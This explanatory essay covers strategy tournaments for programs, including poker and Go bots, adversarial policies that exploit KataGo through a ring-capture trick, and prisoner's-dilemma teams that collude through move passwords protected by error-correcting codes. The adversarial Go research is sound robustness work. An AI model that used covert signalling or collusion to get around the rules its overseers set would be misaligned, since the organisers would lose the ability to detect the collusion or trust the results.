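These conclusions may not hold when markets are incomplete. If A and B cannot bet on the coin, B's error costs B no money directly and affects only how much B saves. A trader who wrongly expects hard times may save more than one who forecasts correctly, and end up richer. How much more the trader saves depends on their utility function, which did not affect survival in complete markets.

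Selection can make prices less accurate even when it favours the trader with more accurate beliefs. Suppose that a coin is fair and that two equally wealthy, equally patient traders with logarithmic utility put the chance of heads at 42 and 60 per cent. The market's estimate starts at 51 per cent, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Selection favours the first trader, whose belief is closer to the truth, so the market's estimate drifts to 42 per cent. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this loss and looks for conditions that prevent it, in a model where some traders let the market consensus influence their beliefs.

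Market selection theory explains how selection favors some coherent agents over others according to their beliefs and patience. Every trader in the calculation above maximizes expected utility from the start, including the ones who vanish. The theory therefore doesn't show that competition produces rational agents, as is sometimes claimed, either by making incoherent agents coherent or by replacing them with coherent ones.

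### A tournament about copying

Massari's traders learn partly from one another. Biologists had long puzzled over when such learning helps. In a model that Alan Rogers published in 1988, agents who copied at random did no better than agents who learned for themselves, because copied information goes out of date when the environment changes and becomes less useful as more agents copy. Most later theorists predicted that successful agents would both copy and learn for themselves.

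Rendell and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Why Copy Others?* with a computer tournament that offered a first prize of €10,000. They received 104 entries, mostly from academics. Three came from school pupils, and one of these finished tenth.

Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours paid little and a few paid a lot, and in every round each payoff had a small chance of changing to a new random value. An agent had three possible moves:

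| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| Innovate | The agent learns a random new behaviour and its exact payoff |
| Observe | The agent sees a behaviour that another agent is using, with possible errors |
| Exploit | The agent uses a behaviour it knows and receives the payoff |

An agent earned nothing in a round it spent on either kind of learning. Selection worked much as in the Moran process, except that every agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round and its chance of becoming a parent depended on its average payoff over its life. Offspring nearly always had the same strategy as their parent. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation.

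The entries first competed in pairs, with each in turn trying to invade a population of the other. The best ten then competed together under a range of conditions. A strategy called discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, won both stages. In the first, it made up 89 per cent of the population on average.

When discountmachine and the second-placed strategy, intergeneration, learned, they almost always did so by observing other agents. Across all entries, strategies that did more of their learning by observing scored higher. Strategies also scored higher if they spent little time learning and did it when payoffs had dropped. The organizers had not expected copying to do so well, since the rules did not penalize other ways of learning more heavily. In the first stage, 53 per cent of observations taught the agent nothing new, usually because it already knew the behaviour.

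Copying worked because the other agents had already filtered the behaviours. An exploiting agent normally uses the best behaviour it knows. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviours has an expected payoff 1.5 times the average, and the best of five about 2.3 times. An innovator can expect only the average. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly. They also rewrote discountmachine to learn only by innovating, and it came last of the ten.

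Copiers need others to discover new behaviours, much as Kaplan's program needed others to bargain. Rendell and colleagues ran simulations in which every agent used the same strategy, and found that the strategies ranked highest in the tournament tended to earn the lowest payoffs when alone. Selection favoured the strategies that took the largest share of the population, even when this lowered payoffs for the whole population. Populations that only copied got new behaviours by mistake, when a copier picked up a random behaviour instead of the one it observed. Without those mistakes, they could not keep their payoffs high. When competing against other strategies, discountmachine and intergeneration still came first and second without copying mistakes, because the other strategies supplied the innovations.

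### Whether discountmachine was an optimizer

Discountmachine did more than copy. To decide how much a known behaviour was worth, it used a formula that intergeneration shared:

$$w_{\text{exp}} = w(1-p)^i + \bar w\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^i\bigr)$$

Here *w* is the payoff the agent remembers, *i* is the number of rounds since it learned that payoff, $\bar w$ is its estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours, and *p* is its estimate, based on the changes it has seen, of how likely a payoff is to change in any round. The factor $(1-p)^i$ is the probability that the payoff is still the same. If it has changed, the best guess is the average, so the formula gives the expected payoff as long as the estimates are right.

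If an agent remembers a payoff of 10 from 20 rounds ago, and the average payoff is 3, the expected payoff of repeating that behaviour depends on how often payoffs change. With a 1 per cent chance of change each round, it is about 8.7, and the agent should prefer the old behaviour to a newly learned one with a payoff of 7. With a 5 per cent chance, it is about 5.5, and the agent should switch. An entry called spyNWork, which came 34th in the first stage, ignored anything older than 25 rounds and otherwise chose the behaviour with the highest remembered payoff, so it would have used the old one in both cases.

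Besides discounting, discountmachine used its estimates to decide whether to learn at all. Fogarty, Rendell and Laland (2012), in *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament*, explain that it computed whether further learning was likely to yield higher future payoffs than continuing with what it knew. None of the other finalists estimated future payoffs in this way. Discounting alone would not make a program a run-time optimizer, since spyNWork's cut-off is also a way of discounting.

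This example is a rough version of that comparison, not the program's own code. An agent's current behaviour earns 4 points a round, and observing has a 47 per cent chance of finding one that earns 6. To observe, the agent gives up the 4 points it would have earned this round. The expected benefit is 0.47 × 2 points in each later round, reduced by the chance that the agent has died or the payoffs have changed. If payoffs change 1 per cent of the time, the total benefit is about 31 points, so the agent should observe. If they change 30 per cent of the time, the total is only about 2, so it should keep exploiting its current behaviour. This may be why the best strategies learned more as the environment became less stable, but only up to a limit.

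Discountmachine predicted the results of its options and took the better one, so it was a run-time optimizer. Its problem was easier than DOWNING's. Axelrod had objected to calculating programs because opponents, unlike the weather, react to what a program does. That objection hardly applied to the copying tournament, where payoffs changed at random whatever an agent did, and agents could not recognize one another or retaliate.

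It is less clear how much the calculation contributed. The rewritten version shows that discountmachine could not have won without copying, but the paper describes no matching test that kept the copying and removed the calculation. Fogarty and colleagues sorted all 104 strategies by their use of memory. Those that estimated how the environment was changing and used the estimate to predict or discount had the highest median score and took ten of the top twenty places in the first stage. However, Rendell and colleagues found that estimating the rate of change had no statistically significant effect once they accounted for how much, when and how a strategy learned. The two findings are compatible if prediction helps mainly by improving the timing of learning. The entrants who wrote predictive strategies may also have been better at designing strategies in general.

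Cownden and Lillicrap also won a later tournament, which offered €25,000 in prize money and let agents build on one another's improvements. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports that these conditions favoured conformity and blind copying.

Neither tournament penalized agents for computation. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that constantly updating predictions may not be worth the computation when the environment varies little, and that natural selection may then produce rules of thumb for discounting old information. Sticklebacks, for instance, rely less on their own experience as it gets older if it conflicts with what they see other fish doing.

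## Contests won by calculation, 1999 to 2024

Discountmachine predicted payoffs that its own actions did not affect. Programs that calculate have also won against opponents who respond to their moves, in games from rock-paper-scissors to poker and Go. Some of these winners still lose badly to an opponent trained to beat them.

### Rock-paper-scissors

A player who picks rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the opponent does. This strategy is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Darse Billings of the University of Alberta banned it from the rock-paper-scissors programming contest he organized in September 1999. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999), he told entrants that they shouldn't want to submit it anyway. A random player is bound to finish in the middle of the field, and it can't come first because it never exploits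 anyone.

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A program that always plays paper gains a quarter of a point a round on average, or 250 points over 1,000 rounds, while the random player averages zero. But an opponent who notices the pattern can switch to scissors and win every round.

The field offered plenty to exploit, because the entries also played what Billings calls a standard set of "dummy bots". The winner was Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor, which takes its name from the poison in *The Princess Bride*. In the film, two characters try to outguess each other over which cup holds it. Egnor's program starts by predicting the opponent's next move, for example by finding an earlier point in the match where the recent moves were the same and checking what the opponent did next. It then considers whether the opponent has anticipated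 this. If the prediction is rock, the possibilities are:

| Assumption | Opponent plays | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is right | Rock | Paper |
| The opponent expects paper | Scissors | Rock |
| The opponent expects rock | Paper | Scissors |

A fourth level would lead back to paper, so the program needs only three. It also predicts its own moves, in case the opponent is doing so, and applies the same three levels to those predictions, so each prediction method produces six candidate moves. The program tracks how well each way of choosing a move would have scored so far and uses the most successful. One of its methods is to guess at random, which limits its losses if an opponent outguesses all the other methods.

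Iocaine Powder won all 25 tournaments in the open competition and came first every time in a further contest among the best programs, according to a report quoted by Boing Boing (2002). The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) lists it third in the second competition, held in July 2000. In *Iocaine Powder*, a post on the forum MetaFilter, ragtag (2019) says the best programs still use variations on Egnor's idea.

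Iocaine Powder is a run-time optimizer, but unlike DOWNING in Axelrod's first tournament, it compares many models of its opponent and drops those that stop working. Wrong guesses also do less harm in rock-paper-scissors than in the prisoner's dilemma. A wrong guess loses at most a point and doesn't set off a cycle of retaliation, because the players have no cooperation to lose.

The random player is safe only if nobody can predict its random numbers. A Slashdot reader recalled a cheating entry that worked out the random number generator and beat the random program in all 1,000 rounds.

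### Booking holidays

The Trading Agent Competition, which researchers at the University of Michigan first ran in 2000, set a much more complicated task. Eight programs act as travel agents, each with eight clients who want to travel within the same five days. The clients differ in the dates, hotel and entertainment they prefer. The programs buy flights, hotel rooms and tickets in 28 auctions that run at the same time, and each program's score is the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent. The task is difficult because the value of each purchase depends on the others. For example, a room on Tuesday is worthless to a client who is staying until Thursday and can't get a room on Wednesday.

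ATTac, by Peter Stone and colleagues at AT&T Labs, won the first competition. For the second, in 2001, they trained a model on past games to estimate how likely each hotel auction was to close at different prices. During a game, the program drew possible prices from these estimates and calculated the best set of trips with and without a particular room. It bid the average difference in profit, which was what the room was worth to it. Suppose low and high prices are equally likely. If prices are low, the program can make a profit of 600 with the room and 450 without it. If they are high, it can make 500 with the room and 480 without. The room adds 150 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the program bids the average, 85.

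An entry called livingagents, much simpler than ATTac, finished narrowly ahead of it in the 2001 final. It used average hotel prices from earlier games to plan all its trips at the start, and never revised the plan. It bought the flights immediately, before they became more expensive, and bid far above the expected prices for the hotel rooms it needed.

The high bids were less risky than they look, because each hotel's 16 rooms a night went to the 16 highest bidders, who all paid the sixteenth-highest bid. If livingagents bid 1,000 for six rooms, other programs' bids normally set the price. But if three copies of livingagents each wanted six rooms on the same night, they would make 18 bids of 1,000 for 16 rooms, and everyone who got a room would pay 1,000, about the value of an entire trip. Like Kaplan's program in the Santa Fe auction, livingagents depended on most of its competitors behaving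 differently.

The result is weak evidence for simple heuristics, since livingagents also forecast prices and chose the plan with the best predicted result. It did this once, while ATTac kept recalculating. This let ATTac use new information about hotel prices, but flights became more expensive while it waited.

### Two ways to win at poker

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, ranked programs in two ways. Under the total bankroll rule, the winner was the program with the highest average winnings against the whole field. Under the instant run-off rule, the organizers repeatedly dropped the program with the lowest average winnings and recalculated the averages without it until they had a winner.

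An invented example with three programs shows how the rules can disagree. The numbers are winnings per hundred hands:

| | vs Solid | vs Exploiter | vs Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solid** | – | +2 | +10 | +12 |
| **Exploiter** | −2 | – | +30 | +28 |
| **Weak** | −10 | −30 | – | −40 |

Exploiter wins on total bankroll, but in a run-off Weak drops out first and Solid then beats Exploiter. The run-off resembles the ecological simulation in which Harrington's program died out after the programs it exploited had disappeared. In 2010 the two rules did produce different winners in two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

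The run-off rewards programs that are hard for the other entrants to beat. Exploitability measures how much a program would lose to the best possible opponent, which may not have entered. In 2011 Michael Johanson and colleagues at the University of Alberta found a practical way to calculate it for two-player limit hold'em. They applied it to programs from the 2010 competition and found that the two winners were more exploitable than a program that had finished behind them.

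### Learning from regret

Many of the strongest poker programs came from a method based on regret, meaning how much more a player would have earned by always choosing some other move. If the player chose $a_t$ in round *t* and the opponent chose $b_t$, the regret for move *a* after *T* rounds is

$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(a,b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\bigr]$$

where *u* is the player's payoff. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, plays each move with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero:

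$$p_{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R_T(a'),0)}$$

If no move has positive regret, the player chooses at random. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that the player opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, for a gain of 1 point over what happened, and scissors would have won, for a gain of 2. The player therefore chooses paper next with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. Suppose it picks scissors and loses to rock:

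| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret added by round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Whatever the opponent does, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use the rule, their strategies averaged over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is the random strategy that Billings banned. Their strategies in any particular round may be far from that equilibrium.

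Poker has too many complete plans for a player to track the regret for each one. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, tracks regret separately at each decision point, defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far. It weights the possible results by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, but not by how likely the player's own choices are to lead there, so that the program keeps learning about situations it currently avoids.

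A game with just three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, shows how this works. Each player gets one card and puts in one chip. The program has the queen and passes, and the opponent bets another chip. Suppose that the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs half the time with the jack. The weights are then 1/2 for the king and 1/4 for the jack. Folding loses 1 chip either way, and calling loses 2 to the king or wins 2 from the jack:

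$$\text{fold: } -\tfrac12-\tfrac14=-\tfrac34 \qquad \text{call: } \tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac14(2)=-\tfrac12$$

If the program has been calling half the time, its current value is −5/8, so calling gains 1/8 of regret and folding loses 1/8. The full method also multiplies both amounts by the chance of getting the queen, which doesn't affect the comparison. The program therefore calls more often. The simulated opponent learns in the same way and bluffs less because its bluffs are losing money. Over many repetitions, its average rate of bluffing approaches one third, where folding and calling are equally good.

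Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, used a descendant of this method to beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals in six-player games in 2019. Both programs calculated a general strategy in advance, which is a trained rule, and then calculated a more detailed strategy for the current hand during play. The detailed strategy was meant to be hard for opponents to exploit, whereas Iocaine Powder is designed to predict what a particular opponent will do.

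In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play can't win on average because every reply to it does equally well. In poker, many replies are mistakes, such as calling large bets with hopeless cards, and an equilibrium strategy profits from them without having to detect them. It still wins less from weak players than a program that identifies and exploits their habits. The theoretical guarantee that an equilibrium player won't lose on average holds only in two-player games, so the evidence for Pluribus, which played six-player poker, is its results.

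### A league with specialist opponents

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, learned first from human games and then by playing other versions of itself. In StarCraft, an early attack tends to beat quick expansion, quick expansion tends to beat heavy defence, and heavy defence tends to beat an early attack. An agent that trains only against its latest version can keep cycling through these strategies, forgetting old counters as it learns new ones.

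DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league, which it described in 2019. The main agents played against themselves and past versions of all the agents, playing more games against the ones that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses. Some played just the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter could specialize in one surprise attack that most opponents would easily stop. If the attack beat a main agent, that agent had to learn to stop it. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters so that they would look for new weaknesses.

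In a tournament, such specialists usually do badly, as Tester did in Axelrod's second. The league was able to use them because DeepMind needed only the main agents to be good all round. The final agents placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. *Digital Red Queen* later used past winners as opponents in Core War, but without agents dedicated solely to finding weaknesses.

AlphaStar's neural network is a trained rule that chooses actions without searching through their possible results, so nearly all the calculation took place before the match.

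### A superhuman program with a blind spot

In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and can capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. Before each move, it explores possible continuations and chooses the move that looks best. The number of visits measures how much it searches. KataGo is therefore a run-time optimizer with a model it learned by playing against itself.

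In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary learned much as KataGo had, but by playing a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo, since a beginner would learn little from losing every game to the strongest one. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but gave the adversary no access to the network's internal parameters.

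The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. When the researchers added a rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the new rule in place. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beats the original KataGo, without the rule:

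| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

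The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The players therefore form a cycle, as types of program do in Core War. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

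### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks with this defence, along with two other approaches. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, a convolutional one that is good at recognizing local patterns, with a transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board. An adversary trained against each defended program still won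 a large share of games. The table adds a second result for the December 2023 network from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI:

| Defence | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
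| Transformer network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The table's win rates don't rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the transformer program was a weaker player to begin with. But each win rate comes from a variation on the ring attack. It is easy to teach a human beginner to avoid the trap in all these variations, but the networks mostly learned to avoid only the ones they had seen.

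The defences did make attacks more difficult. One new adversary beat the network from the nine-round experiment in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find attacks using less computing power. They also suggest methods that train a varied population of agents, as AlphaStar's league did.

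Another adversary exploited a weakness other than the ring. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, which let the adversary revive a group that had seemed lost. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

More recent work has reduced the problem without showing that it is gone. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 existing games by the ring adversary, this cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But resisting an existing attack is much easier than resisting a new one trained against the defended program. KataGo's own training run switched to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Given the 78 per cent in the table,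 the switch may not remove the weakness. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He seems to have won by ordinary good play. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. Shin said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This may be because it searches as though its opponent played the way it does, and such an opponent would see through most traps.

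*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) also reports a gap between ordinary strength and exploitability, in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The experiment trained only one such opponent per agent, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Mistaken beliefs and inconsistent goals

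A fixed version of KataGo loses to the same trick again and again because it misjudges the position. The repetition resembles a money pump, but a money pump depends on cyclic preferences. In most of these games KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. If that estimate were right, its moves could be good ways of trying to win. The losses therefore don't show that it lacks a single consistent goal.

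KataGo's losses to the adversary might show something about its beliefs. A coherent agent that puts its chance of winning at 99 per cent should expect its later estimates to average 99 per cent too. Against the adversary, KataGo's estimates repeatedly fall sharply, in some games after swinging back and forth. Anyone who knew about the ring could make money by betting against KataGo at its own odds, but a coherent agent with false beliefs would lose those bets too. To prove that KataGo's beliefs are incoherent, researchers would need to find a set of bets, each acceptable at KataGo's odds, that together lose it money however the game ends. The attacks on KataGo did not test for this.

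KataGo's wins are also limited evidence of coherence. Self-play corrects mistakes that a copy of the program can exploit, and KataGo's copies apparently almost never built and attacked these rings. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many enthusiasts and professionals who had used the program since 2019 had exploited the weakness either. Cyclic preferences could also go unnoticed if no opponent exploited them.

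An experimenter who studied only KataGo's normal games could explain most of its moves by assuming that it tries to win and judges positions accurately. That explanation would fail once a ring of stones appeared. To predict the next moves, the experimenter would have to assume that KataGo still tries to win but misjudges who is winning.

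## Teams of colluding programs, 2004 to 2020

A tournament ranks programs individually, but an entrant who may submit several can design them to help one another. This happened in 2004, when computer scientists recreated Axelrod's tournaments to mark twenty years since his book. Kendall, Yao and Chong, in *The iterated prisoners’ dilemma*, date their two competitions to July 2004 and April 2005. They kept Axelrod's payoffs, added noise to some leagues, and let people enter more than one program.

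The first competition had 223 entries, 112 of them from a team at the University of Southampton. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, who had entered a smaller team of their own, print the top scores from the league without noise:

| Rank | Program | Entered by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
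| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | Organizers | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT | Slany and Kienreich | 96,291 |

GRIM defects forever once its opponent has defected, as Friedman's entry did in Axelrod's first tournament. Slany and Kienreich think GRIM did well in 2004 because so much of the field defected against anyone outside the Southampton team, and GRIM wasted only one move on such opponents. OmegaTitForTat, a forgiving version of Tit for Tat, lost points trying to restore cooperation with them. (GRIM also played slightly more games, which may account for its lead of 7 points.)

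### Passwords made of moves

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, explain how the Southampton programs worked. The 112 programs formed four teams of 28, each with one leader, the program its authors wanted to win, and 27 helpers. The programs had no way to communicate except through their moves, so they used the opening moves of each match as a password. Every program played its password whatever the opponent did, compared the opponent's opening moves with the passwords it knew, and then chose how to play the rest of the match. In the basic design, the choices were these:

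| | Meets a helper | Meets the leader | Meets a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helper** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Leader** | Defects | Cooperates with its own copy | Cooperates twice, then plays Tit for Tat |

The leader and the helpers had different passwords, and a helper let a program exploit it only if that program played the leader's password. An outside program that happened to play the helpers' password could get cooperation from them, but if it then defected more often than noise would explain, the helpers defected too.

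A small example shows what one helper is worth. Suppose that a leader and a rival both average 2.5 points a round against 20 opponents, and a helper then joins the field. The leader earns 5 points a round from it, and the rival earns about 1, because the helper always defects and the rival soon does the same. Ignoring the password, their averages become

$$\text{leader: } \frac{20(2.5)+5}{21}\approx 2.62 \qquad \text{rival: } \frac{20(2.5)+1}{21}\approx 2.43$$

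The helper raises the leader's average by 0.12 and lowers the rival's by 0.07. With five helpers, the leader averages 3.0 and the rival 2.2.

Helpers can therefore make up for a mediocre leader. If the best independent program averages *A* points a round against other independents and the leader averages only *B*, Slany and Kienreich show that the leader still wins when helpers make up more than this share of the field:

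$$\frac{A-B}{(T-P)+(A-B)}$$

where *T* is the payoff for defecting alone (5) and *P* the payoff for mutual defection (1). If *A* is 3 and *B* is 2.5, the leader needs helpers in just over 11 per cent of the field.

### Making the password survive noise

A longer password takes up more of the match, but players outside the team are less likely to play it by accident. In Rogers and colleagues' experiments without noise, about seven moves worked best. With a 10 per cent error rate, a password of *L* moves works only if both players play it without an error. The probability of this is $0.9^{2L}$, which is 23 per cent for seven moves and 53 per cent for three. Three moves worked best under noise, although a random three-move opening matches one of the team's two passwords a quarter of the time.

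Engineers face the same problem when they send messages over a noisy line, and Rogers and colleagues borrowed their solution, an error-correcting code. The simplest one they used, a Hamming code, adds three checking moves to a password of four. For example, a code can require an even number of cooperative moves in each of three overlapping groups:

- moves 1, 2, 4 and 5
- moves 1, 3, 4 and 6
- moves 2, 3, 4 and 7

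If the password is CDCC, the full opening is CDCCDCD. If noise turns the third move into a defection, the second and third groups each have an odd number of cooperative moves, while the first still has an even number. Move 3 is the only move that belongs to the second and third groups but not the first, so the other program can identify it as the one to correct. The program can find any single error in the seven moves this way.

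A longer code, known as BCH after its inventors, turns a five-move password into 15 moves and can correct three errors. The probabilities at a 10 per cent error rate are:

| Code | Opening moves | Teammates recognize each other | Program tells a random stranger from a teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 53% | 75% |
| Hamming | 7 | 72% | 88% |
| BCH | 15 | 89% | 94% |

The team used the Hamming code in 2004 and the BCH code in 2005. Its leader won the noisy league in 2005 by 5 per cent, although it played only Tit for Tat against strangers. In the researchers' own noisy test field of 18 strategies, Tit for Tat came sixth. When they added a leader with one helper to this field, the team won 48 per cent of tournaments, and with four helpers it won 96 per cent.

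Noise reduced the disadvantage helpers faced from sacrificing themselves. Most of the other strategies lost points by retaliating for accidental defections, while teammates that had recognized each other ignored such accidents. The team won the noisy tests both as a group and through its leader. In the test field with four helpers, the helpers took second to fifth place, and the whole team averaged 2.35 points a round, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider. Helpers that sacrifice themselves generally do poorly in contests without noise, where ordinary strategies can sustain cooperation, so a leader's win there may conceal a low average for its team.

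### Whether collusion was cheating

The Southampton team was open about its collusion. In the University of Southampton's announcement (2004), team member Nick Jennings says the team devised a way for agents to "recognise and collude with one another despite the noise". Rogers and colleagues write that the organizers explicitly invited people to enter several programs. Slany and Kienreich report some debate over whether collusion was cheating, but point out that the call for entries had allowed cooperating strategies.

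In 2004, Slany and Kienreich submitted one leader with 11,110 numbered clones, but the organizers admitted only the leader and one clone. For 2005, the organizers capped teams at 20 programs and added a league for single entries. Many more people entered teams that year, and in the league without noise, programs from different teams took three of the top four places. Slany and Kienreich's leader, Godfather, won with 20 helpers called Hitmen.

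Rules against collusion are hard to enforce. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich also submitted programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the covering email. Apparently nobody noticed that these programs worked with their team.

They also prove that no general method can decide from source code whether two strategies collude. They build two strategies from any program *M*. The first runs *M* and, if *M* finishes, cooperates once and then defects, as an exploiting leader might. The second always cooperates. The first exploits the second only if *M* finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. The proof matters little in practice because organizers can set a time limit and run the match.

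Proving that collusion was intended is harder. In the 2005 league for single entries, two low-ranked programs began to cooperate unconditionally with APavlov, the eventual winner, while it kept defecting. This looked like collusion, but the same two programs also let OmegaTitForTat exploit them, and Slany and Kienreich knew they had not arranged that. They concluded that the moves forgiving strategies use to restore cooperation had probably triggered this behaviour by accident.

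### Whether selection favours sacrifice

In *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi admired the Southampton team's trick but doubted that it could evolve. A mutant helper that recognized the leader and defected against it would earn at least 1 point a round, where a loyal helper earns 0. If the mutant otherwise behaved like a helper, it would always score higher, so selection would replace the helpers with mutants and leave the leader without support. Shalizi allowed an exception for helpers and leaders that are relatives, like sterile worker ants and their queen. But then a helper benefits when the leader reproduces, so the points no longer measure what selection acts on.

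Rogers and colleagues tested their team under selection, using the noisy field and four helpers. A team program took over the population in 94 per cent of ecological simulations. In an elimination contest that repeatedly dropped the program with the lowest total score, the team won every time. When the contest instead dropped the lowest scorer of the latest round, which made luck matter more, the team won 55 per cent of the time.

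These results show that a team can survive selection in a noisy field, but they don't resolve Shalizi's objection. None of the simulations included mutants, so no traitor could arise. The results also count a win by any team program as a win for the team, even if the winner is the leader, whose copies can cooperate with one another after the helpers are gone. The passwords that evolved in Knight and colleagues' 2017 study helped copies of the same program, not a separate leader.

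*Collective Strategies With a Master-Slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial-Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* claims the opposite for populations arranged in space. Shalizi's exception could apply there if offspring stay close to their parents, since a helper's neighbours would then often be its relatives.

In the competitions themselves, programmers chose which programs to enter. A helper's poor score did not stop them from entering another one the next year, because they cared only about the leader's rank. Helpers therefore became more common between 2004 and 2005, although selection among individual programs would probably have removed them. The helpers' behaviour is also consistent with the single goal of making the leader win, though it looks self-defeating if each program is assumed to maximise its own score.

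### Programs that read each other's code

A password uses up moves, and an unrelated program may play it by accident. Programs that can read each other's source code need no password and can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named the resulting solution "program equilibrium" in 2004, though others had studied the idea since the 1980s. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

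The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 points each, and a player who switches to any other program faces a defector and earns at most 1. But one extra space in one program's code makes both defect, so the players have to agree on the exact text in advance.

FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code differs. Each needs a proof about the other first, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. The theorem holds that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the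 proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs cooperate.

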